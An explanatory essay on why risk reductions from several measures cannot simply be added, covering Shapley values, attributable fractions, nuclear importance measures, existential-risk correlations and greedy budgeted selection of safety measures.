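Independence affects only the value of q, which equals p1p2 when the two causes are independent. With more than two causes, removing them all reduces the risk by the probability that at least one occurs. The stand-alone effects add up to the probability that exactly one occurs, so their sum leaves out every case in which two or more occur together.

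| Independent causes | Total risk | Sum of stand-alone effects | Share of the joint effect missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 50% | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| Two of 10% | 19% | 18% | 5% |
| Two of 1% | 1.99% | 1.98% | 0.5% |
| Ten of 10% | 65.1% | 38.7% | 41% |
| Ten of 1% | 9.56% | 9.14% | 4% |

An analyst can safely add the risk reductions from measures against two causes with a 1% probability each. But small individual probabilities are not enough to justify adding, because with ten causes of 10% each, two or more will often occur together.

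Most measures only reduce a cause. If they lower two independent probabilities by d1 and d2, then:

Reduction in total risk = (1 − p2)d1 + (1 − p1)d2 + d1d2

The first two terms are the stand-alone effects, so adding those effects together leaves out only the third term. For example, halving both warehouse risks saves 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.3125.

Adding scores can also overstate the total reduction. A fire engineer may report a reduction of 0.5 in the risk of fire, and a flood engineer a reduction of 0.5 in the risk of flood. Both are right about their own cause, but the figures add up to 1.0 when the total risk of loss was 0.75. Each figure is the measure's marginal effect once the other cause is gone, so adding them is the same mistake as counting one child's life for both the Hib and the measles vaccine. Before adding scores, an analyst has to know whether each one measures the reduction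 in one cause or in the loss itself.

### Ord on existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord deals with this problem by comparing existential risks according to how much each contributes to total existential risk. Existential risks threaten human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The comparison assumes that the catastrophes are about equally bad, but *Total existential risk* mentions that one that also created suffering on an astronomical scale would be much worse than one that only destroyed potential.

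Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, he advises assuming at first that risks are independent, then checking how the results change if they are fully correlated or fully anticorrelated. The table shows the results for two invented risks of 10% and 20%.

| Relation | Total risk | Saved by removing the 10% risk | Saved by removing the 20% risk | Saved by removing both |
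|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully anticorrelated (they never coincide) | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Independent | 28% | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| Fully correlated (the smaller occurs only with the larger) | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Positive correlation lowers both the total risk and the value of removing either risk alone. At the extreme, work on the smaller risk achieves nothing until someone deals with the larger one. As correlation rises, the gap between the effect of removing both risks and the sum of the effects of removing each alone grows from 0 to 2 to 10 percentage points. If Ord is right about the correlations, calculations that assume independence overstate what a single measure achieves and understate how much more a complete programme achieves than the sum of its measures' separate effects.

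A large risk also deserves more priority than its probability suggests. In an example from *A critique of The Precipice*, the probability of extinction is 1/6 from rogue AI and 1/100,000 from an asteroid, a ratio of about 17,000. If the risks are independent, however, the stand-alone effect of removing the AI risk is about 20,000 times that of removing the asteroid risk, which is the ratio of their odds, p/(1 − p). The ratio is higher because removing the asteroid risk helps only in the five-sixths of cases in which AI does not cause extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring such background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing an existential risk.

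Shared causes can also lead to double counting. Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and guesses that a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That makes great power war worth about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific risks he examines. But war adds to existential risk partly by making those specific risks worse, so a list that includes war at 1.7 points and the other risks at full size would count some of the same risk twice.

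### How people divide money between independent risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people take into account that survival probabilities multiply. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall survival probability of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives 3.2%. The smaller increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving, while the larger one exactly doubles it.

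In this model, each risk has a survival probability s and an addressability a, the amount by which s would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. An extra dollar spent on a risk raises overall survival in proportion to its a/s. The money should therefore go first to the risk with the highest a/s. Spending on that risk raises its s and so lowers its a/s, and once the ratio has fallen to that of the next-highest risk, the money should go to both.

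Elga and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters. Across two experiments, 2,072 people passed an attention check. In the first experiment, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. The researchers fitted a simple rule of thumb that weighted survival probability and addressability. Matching the best allocations required weights of 3.63 for survival probability and 2.98 for addressability, but participants' choices implied 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave addressability fairly close to the right weight but largely neglected survival probability.

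The participants weren't simply adding the probabilities, since anyone who did so would have put everything into the most addressable risk. Better information didn't help either. In the second experiment, one group also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival probability. This seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other two conditions, and those who passed did no better. Elga and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing decision makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. This is sensible because decision makers would not have to do the calculation that the participants got wrong.

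The experiment used very large risks. In one problem the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of surviving all three was below 0.1%. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that with risks of 10% or less one can simply add the reductions. Elga agreed that the difference is modest for such risks, and noted that Ord makes a similar point about risks near zero in Appendix D of his book. If one risk has a survival probability of 90% and another 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first risk's survival probability is 80% instead, the improvement is worth 24% more.

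The commenter's rule can rank small improvements however many risks there are, because comparing two risks requires only their own survival probabilities, but it does not work for estimating the total benefit when there are many risks. With ten independent risks of 10% each, cutting one of them by a percentage point reduces the total risk by only about 0.39 percentage points.

### Competing causes of death

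Preventing one cause of death leaves a person exposed to all the others. For example, a man might die of heart disease at 70, or of cancer at 74 if the heart disease were prevented, or live to 85 if both were prevented. Preventing only the heart disease gives him 4 more years, preventing only the cancer gives him none, and preventing both gives him 15.

For a whole population, demographers divide the death rate at each age by cause. They then set one cause to zero, keep the others unchanged and recalculate life expectancy. *The decline of ‘Deaths of Despair’ in Italy* describes this method and its assumption that the causes are independent. In a simplified case where people die at a constant rate of 2% a year, life expectancy is 1/0.02 = 50 years. Suppose heart disease and cancer account for 0.5 percentage points each. Removing either one raises life expectancy to 1/0.015 = 66.7 years, a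 gain of 16.7. Removing both raises it to 100 years, a gain of 50, while the separate gains add up to only 33.3. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so real gains are much smaller, but if the causes are independent, the gain from removing both is never less than the sum of the separate gains.

*A Competing Risk Analysis of Women Dying of Maternal, Infectious, or Non-Communicable Causes in the Kintampo Area of Ghana* estimated how much longer 15-year-old women would live if one group of causes were eliminated. The gains were 6.8 years for infectious diseases, 5.9 for non-communicable diseases and 4.4 for maternal deaths. These add up to 17.1 years, but under the method's assumptions, eliminating all three groups together would add more than that.

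Figures for the United States also suggest, though weakly, that eliminating causes of death together adds more to life expectancy than the sum of the separate gains. *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* cites gains of 0.84 years from eliminating unintentional injuries, 0.26 for suicide and 0.20 for homicide, a total of 1.3, and estimates a gain of 1.5 years from eliminating all injuries together. The separate gains come from an earlier study with data for 1999–2001, so changes in death rates could explain the difference. Injuries also cause a fairly small share of deaths, so the extra gain from eliminating them together should be small.

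The independence assumption probably makes the gains from removing a single cause look too large. Someone in poor general health may be at high risk of both heart disease and cancer, and would then die of one soon after being saved from the other.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that disease programmes may therefore achieve much more than their evaluations show, because evaluators usually look only at the disease a programme targets. In an earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) reason that since nobody can die twice, people have little reason to spend money on preventing anything except the most immediate threats. The man in the example gains nothing from preventing cancer while heart disease is going to kill him at 70. The two efforts are complements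 in the economic sense, because once a programme removes the heart disease, preventing the cancer gives him 11 more years and he has a reason to pay for it.

This argument combines arithmetic, which holds even if nobody changes their behaviour, with a prediction that people will take more care against other diseases after a programme arrives. The prediction needs separate evidence, because life tables hold the other death rates fixed. The economist Chang, in a paper prompted by this argument, finds that health investments are complements only under certain conditions and can otherwise be substitutes. This seems plausible, because money and time a family spends on one kind of prevention are not available for another.

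### The Lives Saved Tool

Health planners often face several causes of death and have several measures against each. Many use the Lives Saved Tool, a computer model of how maternal and child deaths change when more people receive proven interventions. *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover, 2011) explains that the model estimates reductions in deaths from each cause in five age bands, from the first month of life to 59 months.

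The tool multiplies an intervention's effectiveness by its coverage. In the example in *Reducing diarrhoea deaths in South Africa*, an intervention that is 30% effective against a cause of death averts 30% of the deaths from that cause if it reaches everyone. With several interventions, the tool applies prevention before treatment, and each intervention acts only on the deaths that remain after the previous ones. According to *Estimating the child health equity potential of improved sanitation in Nepal*, this procedure eliminates double counting.

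In an invented region, 600 children die each year from diarrhoea and 400 from pneumonia. A nutritional supplement reaches every child and prevents 20% of the diarrhoea deaths and 25% of the pneumonia deaths. A treatment for diarrhoea is 50% effective and reaches 80% of children, so it averts 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of diarrhoea deaths.

| Step | Diarrhoea deaths left | Pneumonia deaths left | Deaths averted in this step |
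|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 400 | |
| Supplement | 480 | 300 | 120 + 100 = 220 |
| Treatment | 288 | 300 | 192 |

Together, the supplement and the treatment avert 412 deaths. Alone, the supplement would avert 220 and the treatment 240, so adding those figures gives 460 and counts 48 deaths twice. Scoring the treatment first instead of the supplement credits the treatment with 240 deaths averted and the supplement with 172, but the total is still 412.

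Like the British cancer study, this calculation assumes that each percentage still applies to the cases that remain. The true total is 340 if the treatment would have saved every child whom the supplement protects from diarrhoea, and 460 if it would have saved none of them.

Subtracting overlap also does not account for children who survive one disease and die of the other. In the example, 312 children avoid dying of diarrhoea. If they face a 3% risk of dying from pneumonia, about 9 of them die anyway. If they are frailer than other children and the risk is 15%, about 47 die, nearly as many as the 48 deaths that the procedure avoided counting twice.

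## Dividing the credit for a joint reduction

In the Lives Saved Tool example, the order of the two measures changed the credit each received but not the total. Anyone who has to report what each measure achieved, or pay suppliers by results, needs a rule for dividing the total. The table shows the four-measure example under three such rules.

| Measure | Stand-alone credit | Last-in credit | Shapley value |
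|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Sum | 98 | 38 | 68 |

Stand-alone credit is the reduction a measure would achieve by itself. Last-in credit is the reduction it adds to the other three, which is what the operator would lose by removing only that measure. Stand-alone credit counts the 30 shared incidents twice, and last-in credit leaves them out. The Shapley value, from game theory, counts each of them once, so its shares add up to the joint effect of 68.

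### Calculating the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a measure's marginal effect over all the orders in which the measures could be introduced. Four measures have 24 possible orders. D adds 18 in all of them and never changes what the others add, so only the order of A, B and C matters.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 0 |
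| B, A, C | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 20 | 5 |

In every order, the credits add up to 50, the joint effect of A, B and C. In the order B, A, C, for example, B has already stopped the 20 incidents that A could also stop, so A adds the 10 that only it can stop and the 10 it shares with C.

The general formula groups the orders by the set S of measures that come before measure i:

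φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of measures, |S| is the number of measures in S, and v(S) is their joint effect. The sum runs over every set that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the measures in S come before i. For A, with D left out, the formula gives 1/3 × 40 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/3 × 10 = 25.

An operator who has the table of incidents can calculate the credit without going through the orders. If k measures would each stop an incident, each gets 1/k of it, because the first measure gets the credit and each comes first among them in 1/k of the orders. A and B therefore each get half of each of the 20 incidents that either would stop. A's total is 10 + 20/2 + 10/2 = 25, B's is 10 + 20/2 = 20, and C's is 10/2 = 5.

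Measures also share the credit equally when all of them are needed to prevent a harm. For the child who needs both the Hib and the measles vaccine, the second vaccine gets the credit, and each comes second in half of the possible orders. The shares are unequal in mixed cases. If A alone would stop an incident, but B and C together would also stop it, A gets two-thirds of the credit and B and C get a sixth each.

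Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for the rule from properties that a good division should have. These are the usual axioms, stated here for safety measures:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint effect.
- Symmetry: two measures that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
- Linearity: if the operator adds up the results of two sites, each measure's share of the total is the sum of its shares at the two sites.
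- Null player: a measure that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties. The null-player property can't be derived from the other three, contrary to what Sempere writes. Giving each of the four measures an equal 17 incidents satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it credits C with more incidents than C can stop. Under the same equal split, a fifth measure that stopped nothing would get 13.6. The null-player property rules out credit for that fifth measure but not for C, which would stop 10 incidents on its own.

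The calculation requires the joint effect of every possible set of measures, which means 16 sets for four measures and more than a million for twenty. Analysts can reduce the computation by randomly sampling the orders in which measures are added, but they still need a way to estimate the joint effects.

### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists divide cases of disease among risk factors. The population attributable fraction of a factor is the share of cases that would not occur if nobody had been exposed to it, provided the factor causes the disease. It measures the stand-alone effect of removing one factor, so the fractions for different factors can sum to more than 100%.

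Suppose a disease develops only in people who carry a certain gene and eat a certain food. Removing either factor would prevent every case, so each has an attributable fraction of 100% and the two sum to 200%. Whenever two causes are both necessary, removing one can substitute for removing the other. Columbia Public Health cites Rowe, Powell and colleagues among the epidemiologists who accept sums above 100%.

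Eide and Gefeller proposed two ways to divide the cases in 1995. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, restate both in terms of cause and effect. A sequential attributable fraction is what removing factor j adds once a set S of other factors is already gone:

SAF(j | S) = [P(disease without S) − P(disease without S and j)] / P(disease)

These sequential fractions sum to the joint fraction in any order, because the probability subtracted at each step is the starting point for the next, so all the probabilities cancel except the first and the last. In the four-measure example, each sequential fraction is a measure's marginal effect in a given order, as a percentage of the 100 expected incidents. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests using sequential fractions when health authorities introduce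 interventions one after another.

If there is no natural order for removing the risk factors, Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction takes the mean of each factor's sequential fractions over all possible orders. This is the Shapley value expressed as a percentage of cases. According to *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors*, averaging resolves the apparent arbitrariness of choosing an order. That holds for dividing the cases, but an authority that has already removed some factors still needs the sequential fraction calculated with those factors already removed.

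Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ischaemic strokes in INTERSTROKE, a study of patients and matched controls in 32 countries. Ten risk factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the researchers sampled 10,000 orders at random. The largest average fractions were 23.0% for high blood pressure, 19.5% for physical inactivity and 15.0% for blood lipids. The ten fractions added up to 88.6%.

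Their method also accounts for one risk factor causing another. Removing inactivity prevents some strokes that blood pressure treatment would also have prevented, and it leaves fewer people with high blood pressure. Earlier calculations usually covered only the first effect. Including both raised the average fraction for inactivity from 16.5% to 19.5% and lowered the fraction for high blood pressure from 23.8% to 23.0%.

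The 88.6% figure compares the real population with an imaginary one in which none of the ten factors had ever existed, so no health programme should expect to prevent that share of strokes. The division also depends on the causal diagram that Ferguson and colleagues assumed, which they describe as at best a rough approximation. Their model leaves out interactions between factors, so for a disease that affects 0.35% of people a year, it makes relative risks multiply. The estimated overlap therefore comes partly from the multiplicative rule, which gave the wrong ranking of pairs in the four-measure example.

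### Importance measures in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers use importance measures to rank the parts of a plant. They start from minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause an accident. Suppose filling the storage tank causes a spill if the valve and the alarm both fail, each with probability 0.1, or if a hose bursts, with probability 0.01. The minimal cut sets are the valve and alarm together, and the hose alone. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the risk of a spill is about 0.02.

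A component's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing it. The valve, the alarm and the hose each score 50%, for a total of 150%. According to the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, analysts calculate this share by setting the component's probability of failure to zero and seeing how far the risk falls. The score is therefore the percentage by which the present risk would fall if that component alone were made perfect.

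Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, explains when these scores can be added. They add for components under one "or" gate, where any single failure is enough. Under one "and" gate, where all the components must fail, the group has the same score as each member. Making both the valve and the alarm perfect would therefore remove 50% of the risk, the same as perfecting only one. The valve and the hose share no cut set, so their scores correctly add up to 100%.

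Risk reduction worth expresses the same improvement as a difference or a ratio. For the valve, the difference is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, and differences can be added under the same conditions as Fussell-Vesely scores. The ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the ratio as 1/(1 − FV), where FV is the Fussell-Vesely score. Ratios should not be added. The valve and the hose each have a ratio of 2, but fixing both leaves no risk, so their joint ratio is infinite. Borgonovo defines the ratio with the reduced risk on top, so readers comparing two analyses have to check which version each one uses.

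*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for maintenance. Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk would rise if a component were always out of action. Without the valve, the risk of a spill would rise from 0.02 to about 0.11, so the last-in credit of the valve as it works now is about 0.09.

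Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced a measure that can always be added. Their differential importance measure is a component's share of the total change in risk when the failure probabilities all change slightly:

DIM(j) = (∂Y/∂xj) dxj / Σ (∂Y/∂xs) dxs

Y is the risk, xj is the failure probability of component j, and dxj is a small change in that probability. The derivative ∂Y/∂xj is the rate at which the risk changes with xj, and the sum covers all components. For the tank, Y = x1x2 + x3, so the rates are 0.1 for the valve, 0.1 for the alarm and 1 for the hose.

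| Measure | Valve | Alarm | Hose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Differential, all probabilities change by the same amount | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Differential, all change by the same percentage | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Shapley value for making all three perfect | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The differential scores add up because the overlap between two tiny changes is negligible, which isn't true of large changes. In the row for equal percentage changes, the valve and the alarm together account for two-thirds of the improvement, yet making both perfect would remove only half of the risk. An engineer can add differential scores when deciding where to make slight improvements, but should recalculate the risk for each combination when planning to replace whole systems.

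The choice between equal amounts and equal percentages also matters a lot. In Borgonovo's worked example with 20 possible failures, one failure ranks 15th under equal percentage changes but first under equal amounts. The example's failure probabilities are fictitious, so it shows only that rankings can differ this much.

### Several funders, one result

Donors and charities face the same problem when several of them contribute to one result. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often measure last-in credit, which they call counterfactual impact. It is the value of the world as it is minus the value it would have had without the donor or charity. Sempere wants to replace it with the Shapley value.

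His first complaint is that counterfactual impacts do not add up to the total impact. In a hypothetical case, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. This leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000, which it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of bednets, the Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000, for a sum of $1.6 million, although together they spent only $1.4 million. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the $1.4 million spent.

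Counterfactual impacts sometimes add up to zero. If Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton, and Newton without Leibniz, neither had any counterfactual impact, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit. The same happens with harm. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, nobody did any harm on the counterfactual measure, because nine others would have done it anyway. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* page recommends using Shapley values as adjustment factors to prevent double counting between organisations.

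Sempere's more serious complaint, beyond the incorrect sum, is that donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up funding worse projects. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, while Q and R need one donation each and produce 10 units each. If both fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and neither can do better by switching alone. Funding Q and R instead would produce 20 units. Each donor's Shapley value is only 7.5 for P, compared with 10 for Q or R, so donors who compare Shapley values choose Q and R.

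The case for counterfactual credit is strongest when Bob has already given his money to P. Alice can then complete P and add 15 units, or fund Q and add 10. If she still compares her Shapley share of P, 7.5 units, with the 10 from Q, she chooses Q, and the world is 5 units worse off. A defender of Shapley values can correctly reply that Bob's payment is no longer a choice, so Alice should treat it as part of the baseline and credit herself with 15 for completing P. But the two methods then agree, because the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact when only one decision is left, as Sempere notes for the case of a single agent.

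Another reply is that large funders deal with one another year after year and adjust to what the others do, so few commitments are as final as Bob's payment. Alice therefore has good reason to consider how her choice will affect Bob's next one. However, a careful counterfactual estimate would have to include his reaction, which a Shapley value does not predict.

Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total benefit per dollar. That is not true in a variation on the four-measure example, at least if donors calculate their values as in the case of Alice and Bob. Suppose one donor can fund only A. A second donor can pay for C or, at the same price, for a new measure, E, which would stop 3 of the 32 incidents that the original four all miss. Her Shapley value is 5 with C and 3 with E, so she chooses C. Together the donors prevent 40 incidents,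 but funding A and E would have prevented 43.

The two sides also disagree about the cost of saving a life. Suppose saving one life requires a charity, an evaluator, a publicist and a donor to spend $5,000 each. Each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000. The Shapley value credits each with a quarter of a life, which implies $20,000 per life, the right figure for planning a new programme. If the other three have already done their part, the donor can save the life for $5,000.

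Shapley values also depend on how an analyst groups the participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million inhabitants. A small organisation then spends $100,000 on reminders and raises the rate to 35%. If the government counts as one participant, the organisation gets credit for half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the analyst splits the same government into ten agencies that are all necessary, the organisation gets credit for only an eleventh, at $2.20 each.

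### Is measure C worth five incidents or none?

Measure C has a Shapley value of 5, although removing it from the full set would not increase incidents. An operator deciding whether to keep paying for C should use its last-in credit of zero, since dropping C would save money without reducing protection.

C's value as a backup for A depends on how often A is out of service, which the Shapley value of 5 does not take into account. If A is out of service 5% of the time, and incidents are no more common then, C can be expected to stop 0.5 incidents a year. The answer would be 5 only if A were out of service half the time.

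However, zero is a poor basis for dividing credit between suppliers. Suppose the operator has promised the suppliers of A and C a fee for every incident their measures prevent. For each of the 10 incidents that both measures can stop, the operator would pay no fee under last-in credit, two fees under stand-alone credit, and one fee if the credit were split equally.

Even so, an operator that pays by Shapley value should first decide which measures it wants. If C's supplier installed a second copy of C, A and the two copies would each get credit for a third of the 10 incidents. The supplier's credit would rise from 5 to 6.7, even though the second copy would prevent no additional incidents.

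Adding last-in credits can understate the loss when an operator removes several measures at once. A and B each have a last-in credit of 10 incidents, but if the operator removes both, C and D would stop only 28 incidents, which is 40 fewer than the full set. The operator has to recalculate the credits after each removal.

The right figure for a measure therefore depends on the decision, as the results for A and C show. The relevant figure for adding measures to those already chosen is the marginal effect in the second row.

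| Question | Figure to use | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many incidents would the measure stop on its own? | Stand-alone effect | 40 | 10 |
| How many more would it stop if B were already in place? | Marginal effect after B | 20 | 10 |
| How many more would happen if the operator dropped only this measure? | Last-in credit | 10 | 0 |
| How much of the joint 68 can its supplier claim, if the claims must add up? | Shapley value | 25 | 5 |

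## Choosing a set of measures under a budget

An operator that cannot afford every measure needs marginal effects to choose a set. Suppose that in the four-measure example the budget is 7, and A costs 4, B 3, C 0.5 and D 2.

Going by stand-alone scores, the operator would choose A and B. The pair costs exactly 7 and scores 40 + 30 = 70, more than any other affordable set (A, C and D come second with 68). But the same 20 incidents count toward both scores, so the pair would stop only 50.

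An organization with a limited budget does better by buying one measure at a time and recalculating, before each purchase, how many additional incidents each remaining measure would stop per unit of cost.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Purchase | Total spent | Incidents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40/4 = 10 | 30/3 = 10 | 10/0.5 = 20 | 18/2 = 9 | C | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 30/4 = 7.5 | 30/3 = 10 | | 18/2 = 9 | B | 3.5 | 40 |
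| 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | | | 18/2 = 9 | D | 5.5 | 58 |

Adding A would still stop 10 more incidents, but it costs 4 and only 1.5 of the budget is left. The operator therefore stops 58 incidents for 5.5, which is eight more incidents than A and B would stop together and costs 1.5 less. No affordable set stops more than 58.

Computer scientists call this greedy selection because each step takes the best purchase available without looking further ahead. Recalculating the effects matters as well as dividing by cost. With a budget of 7.5, an operator that ranked the measures only once, by stand-alone effect per unit of cost, would buy C, A and B and stop 50 incidents. An operator that recalculated would still buy C, B and D.

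### Submodularity

Greedy selection works well when the joint effect is submodular, meaning that a measure never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Formally, for any set S contained in a set T, and any measure i outside T:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

Here v is the joint effect of a set of measures, as in the Shapley formula. For example, A prevents 40 incidents on its own, 30 more when added to C, and 10 more when added to B and C together.

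The number of prevented incidents is always submodular if one effective measure is enough to stop each incident. Adding measure i to S then prevents only the additional incidents that i would stop and nothing in S would. Since T contains everything in S, S misses every incident that T misses. Adding i to S therefore prevents every additional incident that adding i to T would. The same argument holds when incidents are weighted by severity.

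The same approach also works for unreliable safeguards, even if their failures are correlated. On any one occasion, the tank's valve and alarm would each either prevent the overflow or fail to, so the expected number of overflows prevented is an average of ordinary counts. This assumes that adding one safeguard doesn't change how well another works.

Submodularity is a stronger condition than subadditivity. Suppose any one or two of three measures would stop 30 incidents, and all three together would stop 60. The effects are subadditive because the joint effect never exceeds the sum of the stand-alone effects. They are not submodular, because the second measure adds nothing to the first but the third adds 30 to the pair. Checking only that joint effects never exceed these sums therefore does not show that greedy selection is safe.

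### How far greedy selection can fall short

*An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proves that greedy selection of a fixed number of measures achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the joint effect of the best set of that size. This holds if the joint effect is submodular, is zero when no measures are chosen, and never falls when a measure is added.

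To prove the bound, suppose the operator may choose k measures, the best k would stop V incidents, and the measures chosen so far stop v. Adding all of the best k would bring the total to at least V, a gain of at least V − v. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those k measures separately to the current set sum to at least V − v, so one of them must add at least (V − v)/k. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times V, which is less than V/e, or about 37% of V.

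With two picks, greedy selection guarantees at least 75% of the best possible total, and real cases can come close to that minimum. Suppose X and Y would each stop 40 incidents, with none in common, while Z would stop 20 of X's, 20 of Y's and one other. Greedy selection picks Z first because it stops 41 incidents, then adds X or Y for 20 more. The total is 61, about 76% of the 80 that X and Y would stop together.

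The operator can raise the guarantee by doing more calculation. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) describes a method that tries every possible starting set of a given size and completes each one greedily. For ten picks, the method guarantees 65% with no starting set, 69% when it tries each measure as a starting point, and 73% when it tries each pair. Nemhauser and Wolsey also prove that no method can guarantee more with the same order of computation. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) derives better guarantees for choosing at least half of the candidates, which would suit an operator that can afford most of its list.

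All these percentages apply to the joint effect as the analyst has modelled it, so they may not hold for the actual effect if the overlap is estimated wrongly. The condition that an extra measure never lowers the total also excludes Elvik's dominant common residuals rule.

### When prices differ

The 63% guarantee does not apply to greedy selection by effect per unit of cost. Suppose an operator with a budget of 7 has only two options: C, which costs 0.5 and stops 10 incidents, and a system that costs 7 and stops 70. C has the higher ratio, 20 against 10, so greedy selection starts with C and leaves too little money for the system. The operator stops 10 incidents instead of 70. If C had a tenth of the effect at a tenth of the cost, its ratio would be the same, and greedy selection would stop only one incident.

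As a safeguard, the operator can compare the greedy set with the best single measure they can afford, and keep whichever stops more. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best affordable result. To see why, suppose the greedy purchases continue until one exceeds the budget. By the earlier proof, with money in place of picks, the set including this last purchase achieves at least 63% of the best affordable result. By submodularity, that set's effect is at most the effect of the earlier purchases plus the stand-alone effect of the last one. So either the earlier purchases or the last one alone must achieve at least half of the 63%, and the operator can afford either.

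The safeguard doesn't always help. With a budget of 9, greedy selection in the four-measure example again buys C, B and D for 5.5, which leaves 3.5, too little to buy A. The best single measure stops only 40 incidents, so the operator keeps the greedy set, which stops 58. But A, B and D together cost exactly 9 and stop 68, 10 more than the greedy set. The operator can't buy A after B and D because greedy selection has already spent 0.5 on C, which A would have made redundant.

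Running greedy selection once from each measure would have found the better set, because the run that starts with A adds D and then B. In general, when prices differ, running it from every affordable set of up to three measures restores the 63% guarantee. With only four measures, the operator can check all 16 sets.

### Measures that need each other

Greedy selection can fail completely when measures are complementary, meaning that one makes another more valuable. Suppose a gas detector and a shutdown valve would together stop 30 of the 32 incidents that none of the four measures can stop. The valve closes only when the detector signals it, so neither stops any of these incidents alone. Adding the detector to an empty set therefore stops no more incidents, but adding it to a set containing only the valve stops 30 more, which violates submodularity.

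If the detector and the valve cost 1.5 each, an operator using greedy selection with a budget of 7 scores both at zero at every step and buys C, B and D as before. The best affordable purchase is C, B, the detector and the valve, which together stop 70 incidents for 6.5. If the detector and the valve were the only options, greedy selection would achieve 0% of the best result.

The easiest remedy is to bundle the detector and valve into a single option that costs 3 and stops 30 incidents. After C, this bundle and B tie at 10 incidents per unit of cost, and the budget covers both. Bundles become awkward when they share a part. If the detector could also trigger a sprinkler, the price of the second bundle would depend on whether the operator had already bought the first, so the list would also need an option with all three devices.

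Another remedy is to put the interactions into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which each measure is either bought (1) or not (0). Write a, b, c and d for the four measures, g for the detector and h for the valve:

Maximise 40a + 30b + 10c + 18d − 20ab − 10ac + 30gh

subject to 4a + 3b + 0.5c + 2d + 1.5g + 1.5h ≤ 7

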